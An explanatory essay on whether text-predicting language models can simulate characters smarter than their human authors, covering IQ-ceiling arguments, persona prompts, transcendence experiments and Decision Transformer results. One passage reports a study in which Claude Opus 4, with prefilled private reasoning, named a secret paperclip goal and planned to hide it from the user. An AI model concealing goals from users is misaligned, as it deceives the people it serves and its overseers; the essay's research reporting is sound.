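The bound applies to any network, however weak or capable, so people who accept it can still disagree completely about what to expect. *The Limit of Language Models* calls it "completely laughable" to suppose that even the most capable human contributor to the training text sets the ceiling, and argues that text prediction can scale to superintelligence. Dearnaley is much more doubtful. He argues that even a base model with enough computing capacity to simulate someone with an IQ of about 1000 wouldn't do so, because nobody like that wrote any of its training text. Both views are consistent with janus's bound, since they differ over what training teaches a network to do with its computing capacity.

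### One forward pass and a long text

Dearnaley states that a simulated agent can have no more computational capacity than the network has in a single forward pass. This limit is too strict for a character whose speech takes many passes to generate, because each pass can use results in the text that earlier passes produced.

Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. A network that can manage only a small step in each pass cannot work out the product instantly, as the prodigy would. The same network might get the right answer when simulating a plodding schoolboy who writes out all his working. A user who wants the correct product may therefore do better with the schoolboy, even though the prodigy sounds more gifted.

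The schoolboy's method works only if the network makes very few mistakes. Suppose errors are independent and one uncorrected error ruins the answer. If the network gets each single-digit multiplication right 99.9% of the time, it will get all 400 right about 67% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that drops to about 2%. Errors in the additions would lower both figures further.

When a network writes a long text, it is therefore limited by what it can compute over all its passes, and formal results on step-by-step reasoning make this limit precise for some kinds of network. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay made this point in practical terms, comparing a language model's output to a person's first thought. People improve on their first thoughts by questioning them when the answer is important, and the commenter expected programs built around language models to do something similar.

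More steps may not be enough for every problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that only thinks faster than a human, and thought that "strong superhumanity" would involve something more. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction by using "narrowly superhuman" for performance on individual tasks. On that definition, a system that repeatedly simulates many narrowly superhuman minds for long periods is still only narrowly superhuman.

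A reader who commented on Arbital's chess example pointed out that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all of its calculations on paper. The person wouldn't need to be good at chess, only to follow the program correctly for an extremely long time. A network that follows written instructions reliably enough could likewise simulate a character carrying out any procedure that somebody has written down, given enough room and time. If nobody has written one down, the network has to find its own, and extra passes will help only if it can tell a promising step from a useless one.

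## Superintelligent characters learned from human fiction

A network could have enough computing capacity to voice a superintelligence and still write a poor one, because everything it learned about superintelligences came from people who had never met one. The argument goes like this:

1. People wrote the training text, and none of them was superintelligent. What the text contains about superintelligence is human speculation, much of it from novels and film scripts.
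2. A predictor continues a text as the text's likeliest source would.
3. The likeliest source of a text about a superintelligence is a human author.
4. So a prompt that names a superintelligence produces a human author's idea of one.

Suppose a prompt asks for the scene in which a machine reveals its proof of a famous unsolved conjecture. A novelist couldn't write the proof, so they would describe the mathematicians' faces and cut to the next morning. Even a base model that could find the proof should, if it predicts well, put most of its probability on the scene ending before anyone reads the proof. Making the network bigger wouldn't change this, because a bigger network would only imitate the novelist more faithfully.

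### How well the premises hold

Almost none of the training text came from superhuman authors. One exception is text that groups of people wrote slowly, with much debate and many drafts, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Dearnaley, in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, expects a very capable base model to produce such text in a single pass without editing, which no person can do. He considers this ability superhuman and useful, but expects it to reach a limit. Another exception is text produced by narrow machines such as chess programs, which have outplayed every human for about two decades and whose games circulate online in the same notation as human games. When a prompt names two such programs as the players, the network has to simulate a superhuman source, and its training text included many real examples of that source's games. Neither exception is the all-round superintelligence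 that people usually ask for.

The premise about the most likely sources is weaker, because a text depends on more than its author's mind. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay pointed out that a biology paper also depends on what happened in the experiment, and next year's social media posts will depend on next year's politics. To predict such text very accurately, a network might need better models of biology and politics than any human has. The commenter described the network as predicting what people would experience, which may differ from what they would have predicted.

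A model's knowledge wouldn't automatically reach a fictional superintelligence, since a good predictor of novels leaves out biology that the novelist didn't know. The commenter suggested having the model predict text that it wrote itself. A network with an accurate picture of the world should represent the fact that language models contain a great deal of knowledge. Its prediction about whether it uses that knowledge could be partly self-fulfilling, and the commenter thought post-training might determine which prediction it makes. The premise that a model predicts what a likely author would write fits base models best, because reinforcement learning can reward a right answer that no likely author would have given.

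### Dearnaley's estimate

Dearnaley imagines a base model that has the computing capacity to simulate someone with an IQ of about 1000 but never would. He then asks how far developers could push it toward cleverer characters with prompts and further training. They would have a little text from people with IQs up to about 160, which roughly one person in 32,000 reaches. He thinks a network could "probably" extrapolate from that text to 180, "maybe" to 200 and "perhaps" to 220, and he allows 240 to be generous.

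These figures are all guesses, and no experiment or calculation supports them. They also go beyond the range that IQ tests can measure. On the usual definition, in which 15 points make one standard deviation, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. Only about eight billion people are alive, so nobody can calibrate a test at that level. His 240 is easier to interpret as a character noticeably smarter than the smartest human who ever lived, but nowhere near the hypothetical 1000.

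He argues for a ceiling by ranking the effects of greater intelligence from easiest to hardest to predict.

| Order of effect | What the more intelligent system gains |
|---|---|
| Zeroth | It solves the problems that the less intelligent system usually solves, but faster and more accurately |
| First | It has a larger vocabulary and more skills, and reliably solves problems that the other solves only occasionally |
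| Second | It sometimes solves problems that the other had essentially no chance of solving |
| Third | Its new abilities combine with each other and with its old ones in unobvious ways |
| Fourth and higher | It grows up among equals, learns from teachers as intelligent as itself, and builds on the work of equally intelligent predecessors |

Dearnaley thinks zeroth-order and first-order effects are fairly easy to extrapolate, even to an IQ of 1000. The resulting character would do what an ordinary person can do, but ten times as fast, with ten times the vocabulary and almost no mistakes. He thinks the higher-order effects are harder to predict and more important. Knowledge built up by earlier generations seems the hardest to get from a prompt. If Einstein had been born in 1600, he would not have found general relativity, because the mathematics and measurements it depended on didn't exist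 yet. A superintelligent character likewise has no civilization of superintelligent predecessors to draw on.

His argument is most open to challenge on second-order effects. He acknowledges good evidence that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because the tests have a built-in pass mark, and that they grow gradually on more sensible measures. A network could extrapolate the trend of an ability that grows gradually. He still believes that some achievements are completely out of reach for anyone with an IQ below 180, and that these are inherently hard to predict without having seen an example.

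He uses film geniuses to show how badly people extrapolate. He thinks writers with IQs of 80 to 120 are abysmal at imagining a character with an IQ of 160, and that one can list the mistakes a genius will make as soon as a film introduces the character. He names *Real Genius* and *I.Q.* as debatable exceptions, and thinks *The Big Bang Theory* was probably the first mass entertainment to portray rather smart people accurately. He says most viewers who weren't nerds didn't notice anything new about it.

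Unrealistic geniuses in films are weaker evidence about networks than they seem. Screenwriters want a good story, and a genius who makes no mistakes can ruin one, so films reflect writers' aims as well as their abilities. Networks are also trained on a great deal of text by people cleverer than most screenwriters. The films do show that the training text contains many unrealistic geniuses, and that audiences gave writers little reason to improve them.

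Dearnaley thinks the only reasonable way to get past an IQ of 240 is to have the IQ-240 characters write at least another Internet's worth of text and then train a new network on it. He generously assumes that the new network needs 2.4 times as many weights and therefore 2.4 times as much text. If each word also takes 2.4 times as much computation to produce, the total is 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8 times the computation needed to simulate the writing of the original Internet. Each time the IQ is raised by a factor of $k$, the computation grows by a factor of $k^2$. His estimate leaves out physical experiments, although he finds it implausible that simulated scientists could do without them.

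One commenter objected that this assumes a model can be improved only with higher-IQ text of the same general kind. In a postscript prompted partly by the comments, Dearnaley added an exception. A program can check a sufficiently detailed mathematical proof, and automated tests can check small pieces of software. Where feedback is fast, reliable and cheap, a system could generate its own training data and might reach far superhuman levels. He suggested that "IQ 1000" mathematicians might arrive long before comparable scientists, because scientific research takes much longer to verify. He suspected that the exception wouldn't cover all of science and engineering. Where it does apply, the fiction argument fails, because whether a proof checker accepts a proof doesn't depend on what anyone imagines a genius would write.

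### Prompts that claim too much

In 2023, Cleo Nardo applied the same reasoning to everyday prompts in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay mainly about chatbots that turn into the opposite of what their developers wanted. Nardo compares two characters. Alice is a smart, honest assistant in an Oxford library with access to an online encyclopedia. Jane is perfectly honest and has an IQ of 9000 and a computer with unlimited power. According to Nardo, Jane will make more stupid mistakes than Alice.

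Praise in a prompt helps only if characters who receive that kind of praise on the real internet are more likely to answer correctly. A truthful writer might call somebody smart but would almost never report an IQ of 9000, so the number suggests that the text is fiction. Nardo describes each woman as a mixture of an "actually-smart" character and a "Hollywood-smart" one, with more of the Hollywood-smart character in Jane. A story is more likely to say that Jane invented a gadget, but she is less likely to give a correct blueprint for it.

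One can put this in terms of the sum over possible writers. Let $f$ be the probability that the text is fiction, $r$ the rate at which a real person who fits the description answers correctly, and $h$ the rate for a fictional genius. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-f)\,r + f\,h$$

Suppose that $h$ is 50%. A claimed IQ of 120 might give $f$ = 5% and $r$ = 70%, for a total of 69%. At 160, with $f$ = 20% and $r$ = 90%, the total rises to 82%. At 9000, even if a real person with that IQ would never be wrong ($r$ = 100%), $f$ = 99% brings the total down to about 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how increasing the claimed IQ can first raise the total and then lower it.

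Nardo argues that adding a sentence to the prompt declaring the story completely true may not fix this, because a predictor can treat that sentence as one more line of fiction. Novelists have long made such claims. Daniel Defoe's preface to *Robinson Crusoe*, for example, presented the book as a true history.

Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, gave developers similar advice in a 2023 talk. He suggested telling the model that it is a leading expert or has an IQ of 120, but warned against asking for an IQ of 400. That request might take the model outside its training data or, worse, into the science fiction in that data, so that it starts to play a science-fiction role. He thought the best IQ to ask for was somewhere in between.

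Karpathy offered this as a hunch, and Nardo argues that Jane would make mistakes but reports no scores. Both claims depend on fictional geniuses being bad at the task. Nardo's sample question for Jane is the capital of France, and a film genius would surely say Paris. If $h$ is as high as $r$, the network's certainty that Jane is fictional makes no difference.

### What newer models take from fictional AIs

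Later research has found signs of fictional AIs in trained assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", then planned how to hide this from the user. An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that particular goal, and conclude that the network picked it from familiar portrayals of AI.

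The prefilled words presupposed a secret goal, so the result isn't evidence that Claude has one. It is good evidence that a language model can use stories to fill a gap in an AI character's description. But a stock goal is easy to copy, and the example provides little evidence about whether the character's problem-solving also comes from stories.

The default assistant seems to draw at least as much on real people as on fictional characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used system prompts to have three open models play 275 human and non-human roles, including an editor and a jester, and asked questions that different characters should answer differently. It then computed a direction for each role, which is a pattern of numbers in the model's internal activity associated with playing that role. According to Marks and colleagues, the default assistant lies at one extreme of an axis in the resulting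 map, close to helpful, professional human types. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, so post-training didn't create it. Marks and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that internal patterns for chatbots such as Alexa and for computer-controlled video game characters are active during ordinary conversations with an assistant.

A model prompted to play a superintelligent assistant may therefore draw on consultants and editors as well as HAL 9000. The fiction argument depends on the word "superintelligent" shifting the mixture decisively toward HAL, which neither work tested.

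### Extrapolating competence

A network might be able to simulate a superintelligent author without having seen one if it has learned competence as a trait that comes in degrees. It has read novices, graduate students and leading experts on the same subjects, and it could extrapolate beyond the experts. Networks represent some traits in a form that researchers can turn up or down. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work that found directions for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and showed that these directions cause the corresponding behavior. Competence may be harder to turn up than flattery, because a stronger push toward it could produce only a more confident tone and longer words.

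Chess would allow a clean test of whether a network can extrapolate skill. Researchers could train it on games labeled with the players' ratings, leave out everyone above a certain rating, and then prompt for players above that cutoff. If the moves keep improving as the requested rating rises past the cutoff, the network has extrapolated. Beating the players in the training data wouldn't be enough, since an imitator can do that by averaging out their individual mistakes. For language models, similar evidence would be that turning up a competence direction raises scores on new problems above what the model achieves when prompted with any description of a real expert. Even then, the improvement might consist only of Dearnaley's zeroth-order and first-order effects, with fewer slips and more reliable success on problems that experts sometimes solve.

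### Separating fiction from fact

A model that predicts text well may also learn the difference between how people write about imaginary geniuses and how they document real ones. A user could then avoid getting a film-style genius by asking for the superintelligence's work in a documentary form, such as a technical report.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a related distinction inside Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They compared its internal activity when it acted as the default assistant, played one of four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature was active in 4.3% of the assistant's replies, in all the stories, and in at least 97.5%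 of the samples for three of the assigned characters. When the researchers turned it up, the text gained literary flourishes and the characters had more depth. When they turned it down, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a character, often with an assistant's preamble. They consider this feature part of what they call an Immersive Simulation Mode, and they found a comparable mode in Llama-3.1-8B.

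However, the feature doesn't separate fiction from fact. It was active in only 45% of the English teacher's samples, apparently because she resembles the assistant, though she was as imaginary as the janitor. To support the reply about documentary frames, researchers would have to give a model the same hard problems and the same claims about the solver's ability, once in a film script and once in a technical report. If the model scored higher with the report, that would suggest that the frame matters and that the model can use it.

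Better detection of fiction could also hurt the user, because the predictor will assign a higher probability that a report about somebody with an IQ of 9000 is invented, however dry its style. The problem may shrink as true accounts of very capable AI systems accumulate, because a claim of extraordinary ability will then be weaker evidence of fiction.

### Style and problem-solving

The remaining reply is that fiction affects how a superintelligent character talks more than how well it solves problems. A model could give Jane a cold voice and grand pronouncements and still use its full ability in algebra when someone asks her to solve an equation.

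Marks and colleagues note that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known any better, or may even be hiding a coded message in the numbers. Imitation can turn an author's honest mistake into a deliberate one by the model. A screenwriter who knows no physics may give a genius a wrong equation, and a model that knows the physics may then reproduce it because it is what such a character would say. The reply depends on this being rare, at least in models that developers have since trained to answer correctly.

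How the user asks for a superintelligent character may make a difference. Danilov and colleagues found that features for the assistant's characteristic behavior, such as offering help or reassurance, were active on average in about 82% of the assistant's samples and 57% of the role-play samples, but almost never in stories. If larger models work the same way, the prompt "You are a superintelligence" should preserve more of the assistant than "Write a story about a superintelligence". But these features reflect the assistant's manner, and the study didn't measure whether the characters could solve problems.

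Researchers could use its method to test this by giving a model new mathematics problems while turning the immersion feature up and down. If the prose became more theatrical and the scores stayed the same, the fictional frame would be affecting only style. If the scores fell as well, the result would give some support to Nardo and Karpathy's view. The test would have to require a complete solution each time, because a model writing fiction can also skip the proof and describe other characters' reactions to it.

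## Outperforming the people who wrote the training data

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He therefore thinks many people misunderstand the task when they conclude that a network trained to predict human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

Suppose somebody publishes a table in which each row gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the table only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A network reading from left to right is given the product first, so it has to factor the number to predict the rest of the row. A novelist could use the same method as the table's author to write a heroine who factors a number at a glance, but a network predicting her answer would have to factor the number.

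Yudkowsky's other examples include a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write such a list by starting from the texts, but predicting a text from its code would require reversing the hash. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers are milder examples of writing that is harder to predict than to produce.

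The training penalty therefore keeps falling as a network improves beyond the human level. A network that guesses each digit of a number's prime factor with a one in ten chance of being right gets a penalty of $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3, per digit, while a network that could factor the number would get almost none.

A network with superhuman abilities might still simulate only human-level characters, because a good predictor of human text reproduces people's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows you well enough to make your mistakes when she plays you, which wouldn't show that she is as error-prone as you are.

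The format of a prompt could matter more than a character's reputation. Suppose a network has learned to factor large numbers. Given a table of products and their factors, it should produce the factors of the next number. But if the prompt is a story in which someone reads the same number to a famous mathematician at a dinner party, a good predictor should have her say that she doesn't know the factors.

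### What training rewards and what a network learns

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that the prediction task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but they dispute how much this implies about what models will learn. One critic pointed out that people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we can infer very little about their abilities from their wish to succeed. A network has limited computing capacity, and training divides it among everything in the text. A network that gives up on reversing hashes and improves its grammar will probably lower its penalty more than one that keeps trying. The critic thought human error would work similarly. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is to reproduce the process that causes it, and random mistakes are about as hard to predict as lottery numbers.

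A commenter made a related point with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before you play. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who wins a third of the time has shown no skill, because random play does equally well.

Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. His argument does rebut that claim, which removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that any particular network will get past that level.

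A commenter in the same discussion asked whether a network does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting it. One could test this by asking a model how a news story will turn out, and separately having it write a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people take. The commenter expected each method to be better in some ways, since a model picks up tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

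If the network does most of its useful thinking by imitating human reasoning, it is at its most capable when it writes a character who reasons aloud, in recognizably human steps. If it does most of that thinking in order to predict text, it may have abilities that none of its human characters use. The commenter expected an extremely powerful predictor to think mostly in this second way, but thought AI would transform the world well before anyone built one. The question therefore remains open for the systems people use.

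A reader who reviewed the essay said the debate had become academic by 2024, because developers were training networks on synthetic data and human feedback as well as human text. The debate still matters for base models and for whatever an assistant inherits from one.

### Majority vote as a source of skill

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied whether a network trained purely to imitate people can outdo all of them at their own task. They call this transcendence, and they define it in a simplified setting. Suppose $k$ experts write the training text, and each is equally likely to answer any given question. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. A perfect predictor of this text learns the average of the experts:

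$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns on a test. A model $\hat{f}$ transcends its experts if

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

At a temperature of 1, the model can't outperform the best expert in this setting. Sampling from the average of the experts' answer distributions is equivalent to picking an expert at random and copying that expert's answer. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them.

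A lower temperature can change the result. Imagine two chess players and a test in which every position offers five moves, only one of them right. The first player always finds the right move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and the second does the reverse. In an opening, the right move has a probability of (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6, and each of the four wrong moves has (0 + 0.2)/2, or 0.1. Endgames give the same figures. If half the test positions are openings, each player scores 60%, and so does a model that samples from the average at temperature 1. The usual temperature formula then gives these results:

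| Temperature | Right move | Each wrong move | Forty right moves in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | about 1 in 750 million |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% | 88% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model becomes perfect using only moves that at least one of the players knew. At a temperature near zero, it always picks the answer with the most support, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. The player who knows the position votes for the right move, and the other player spreads votes evenly over all five. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when the most popular answers score higher than the best expert does.

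The vote can also work with one person's answers. A model can provably outperform a single expert who knows the right answers but sometimes gives a random one instead, because the random mistakes are spread across different answers and the right answer remains the most common.

Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If six players in ten fall into one trap and the other four find the right move, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the right move's probability from 40% to 31%. Near zero, the model almost always falls into the trap.

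### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million weights on games from the chess site Lichess, taken from a collection of about a billion. They limited each network to games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks trained only on the written moves and the result of each game, without ratings, a picture of the board or the rules. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

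At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The third network didn't exceed the players it had learned from.

To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues looked at 100 games by the first network. In each position, they compared the move it chose at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions the gain was more than five points. This fits the idea of a vote. A weak player can play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

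They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. For positions that occurred often, they measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves, and found that the choices were less evenly spread in the datasets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Better players' remaining errors may come from things that they all fail to understand.

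This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the measurement mostly left out the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. None of the networks got far past 1500, which could also be because a network of this size, playing without a board, can't do much better whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help to tell the two explanations apart.

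The experiment also didn't involve any characters. The improvement came entirely from the sampling rule. Nobody asked the networks to play like a master, and they had no ratings from which to learn what a master's games look like.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

The proof that plain sampling can't outperform the best writer in the training data assumes that everyone writes about everything equally often, but real experts write mostly about their own fields. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each would score 70% on a test split evenly between the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the training answers in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model sampled at temperature 1 will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%, of the time.

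Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and give a condition for it. Let $r_x(a)$ be expert $a$'s average reward on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the probability that an answer to $x$ in the training text comes from $a$. With two experts $a$ and $b$, a model sampling at temperature 1 can outdo both only if, on average over the test,

$$\big(r_x(a) - r_x(b)\big)\,\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big) > 0$$

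The expert who knows more about a question must also be more likely to answer it. Otherwise the model gives too much weight to people who write confidently about subjects they don't understand.

Abreu and colleagues used invented facts to test selection and two other routes to transcendence. They kept the structure of a database of real facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, then had simulated experts write simple sentences about the invented facts. Because the names were fictional, a network couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

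In the test of voting, called skill denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, learned from 100 such experts and then answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The true answer could win with only about 20 votes in 100, as long as the false beliefs were scattered among many answers.

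In the test of selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The network's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. It improved steadily as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

The last test, of skill generalization, used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which country a composer was born in and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the composer's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter Llama model on the individual facts, together with 80,000 two-step facts that some single expert knew. It learned nearly all the individual facts. It got 34% of the test questions right, while crude shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type got 20%. Rewording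 the individual facts in varied ways raised its score to 37%. When it was allowed to write down the intermediate fact before answering, its score rose above 60%.

A model can therefore answer questions that none of the people who wrote its training data could, but this model did so far less reliably than it recalled individual facts. It could recall both facts needed for nearly every answer but usually failed to combine them in one step. Writing down the composer's country first split the hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

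### Asking for a high score

These experiments don't include requests for a better performance than is typical, such as a user asking for a genius. The Decision Transformer takes such requests, and janus cited it as a "supreme counterexample" to the idea that imitators can't exceed the people or programs they imitate. According to janus, it matched the best methods of its kind despite training on random behavior.

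Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each step of a recording consists of the score still to come, the current situation and the action taken. The remaining score is known during training because the episode is already over. To use the network, a person enters a high target score and the current situation, and the network predicts the action to go with them. The program then subtracts any points earned from the target and repeats the process. The target works rather like a persona prompt, since it sets how good a player the network predicts.

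In one task, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. Random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while a network that imitated all the attempts without a target score succeeded 1.6% of the time.

At a 3.1% success rate, 10,000 random attempts include about 310 successes. When Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate only the successful attempts, it succeeded 95.1% of the time. In this task, asking for a high score had roughly the same effect as discarding the failures. The training data already contained good examples, and the score let the network distinguish them from the bad ones.

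janus's description also runs two results together. The key task and a small demonstration of finding the shortest path through a network of points did use random data. The comparisons with the best existing methods on Atari games and robots did not. Their recordings came from programs that were learning to play, or that already performed at about a third of expert level, sometimes with expert recordings mixed in.

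A superintelligent character corresponds to a target score higher than any in the data, and results with such targets are mixed. Chen and colleagues found it useful in Seaquest, an Atari game, to request more points than any recorded episode had earned. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) extended the method to 41 games and reported that the network's three best attempts beat the best training demonstration by a significant margin in a number of them. That comparison uses only the best cases on both sides, so it doesn't show how well the network usually played.

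*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a less encouraging pattern in such systems. Performance followed the requested score up to about the highest score in the data, then dropped sharply for higher requests. Nardo and Karpathy expected something similar from prompts that claim an absurdly high IQ, where the model might imitate fiction about such characters. The cause is different for a network playing Atari, which has no examples of what should follow such a high score.

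Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out mathematically when this kind of request succeeds. A perfect predictor that is asked for score $g$ in situation $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, g) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded players chose the action, and the fraction measures how strongly the action is associated with the requested score. The formula leads to the best possible play if the target is the best achievable score, such scores occur in the data, and luck has almost no effect.

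When luck matters, the predictor can confuse a lucky player with a skilled one. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a safe action always pays 0.99, and a gamble pays 1 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers have scored exactly 1, so a request for 1 makes the predictor gamble every time and earn 0.01 on average. A request for 0.99 would make it choose the safe action. Similarly, a character who became a millionaire overnight, when asked for advice, may recommend buying lottery tickets.

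In another of their examples, no request gets the predictor to perform as well as it could. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but the recorded players chose it only 10% of the time, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and they chose it 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes in the data, so a predictor asked for success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% for the players it learned from and 90% for always choosing the good action.

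Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that these predictors can't in general combine the good parts of different attempts, which is called stitching. Suppose one traveler takes a good route from A to B and then gets lost, and another starts at B and takes a good route to C. An ideal learner would combine the two good halves, and methods that evaluate each step separately can do this. A predictor that learns from the total score of each journey may fail even with unlimited data, because neither journey shows the whole good route with a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 textbook, still calls the inability to stitch the central limitation of the approach and covers several variants designed to overcome it.

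Relying on excellent examples can also require a huge amount of data. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the number of recorded attempts needed grows like $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, so a 20-step task needs about ten billion. They conclude that the best attempts in the data fundamentally limit the method. Choosing the target score is also awkward. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) proposes an algorithm that picks a suitable target for each game from the recordings, so nobody has to know in advance what a good score is, but the recordings must include expert-level play.

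### Fewer errors, combined skills or new ones

Most of the clear improvements in these experiments came from removing errors, picking out the better sources, or combining facts from different sources. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues say their taxonomy doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. The high scores in Seaquest and some other Atari games come closest to an exception, but they may only reflect fewer mistakes.

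Fewer slips can still make a great difference in long calculations, as they did in the schoolboy's multiplication. If the people who wrote the training text each get 5% of steps wrong, any one of them will complete a 100-step calculation correctly about 0.6% of the time. A model that gets 0.1% of steps wrong will do so about 90% of the time, even though those people could have done each step themselves.

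Voting can't produce a step that nobody in the training text would take, and it suppresses good steps that only a few people would take. Suppose one chess player in ten would play a brilliant sacrifice, and the other nine would play the same routine move. At a temperature of 0.5, the sacrifice's probability falls from 10% to about 1%, and at temperatures near zero the model almost never plays it.

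A persona prompt could help in this case by changing how much weight the model gives each player. If a description of a chess master makes the one player who sees the sacrifice 20 times as likely, relative to the others, the probability of the sacrifice rises to 69%, and a low temperature then makes it almost certain. The prompt and the temperature together could give the user the best player's insight without her occasional slips. If she would miss a move too, no description of a known player would produce it. The network would have to extrapolate beyond her, and the experiments with high target scores suggest that this works only occasionally and not very far past the best examples.

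## What a character from the future could know

A character who reasoned better than any known expert would still need facts to reason from. Someone who prompts a model with "a textbook from 2060" hopes to read things that nobody knows yet. Which of the three limits applies depends on the kind of thing they hope to read.

Some of the new material in such a book would only connect facts that people have already published. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later supported him. A network trained on the medical literature of 1985 would have had both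 facts, but the training-text limit might have kept it from connecting them, since it was predicting authors who had not done so. Here the future date might help, because somebody writing in 2060 would probably know about the connection.

Other parts of the book would follow from existing knowledge by reasoning. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an article in *Nature*, says that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called the result a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. The disproof required no experiment, so an earlier model didn't lack the information for it. Whether a character can produce a result like this depends on the computing limit.

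The book would also report elections, earthquakes and drug trials that haven't happened yet. No archive records who will win the 2056 American presidential election, and no amount of reasoning about today's archives will identify the winner. This is the information limit, and it applies to a character of any intelligence. Even *The Limit of Language Models*, which forecasts that text prediction will reach superintelligence, accepts a similar limit. It says that the written record may fit several possible worlds, and that it may be impossible even in principle to learn features of our world that people know nothing about.

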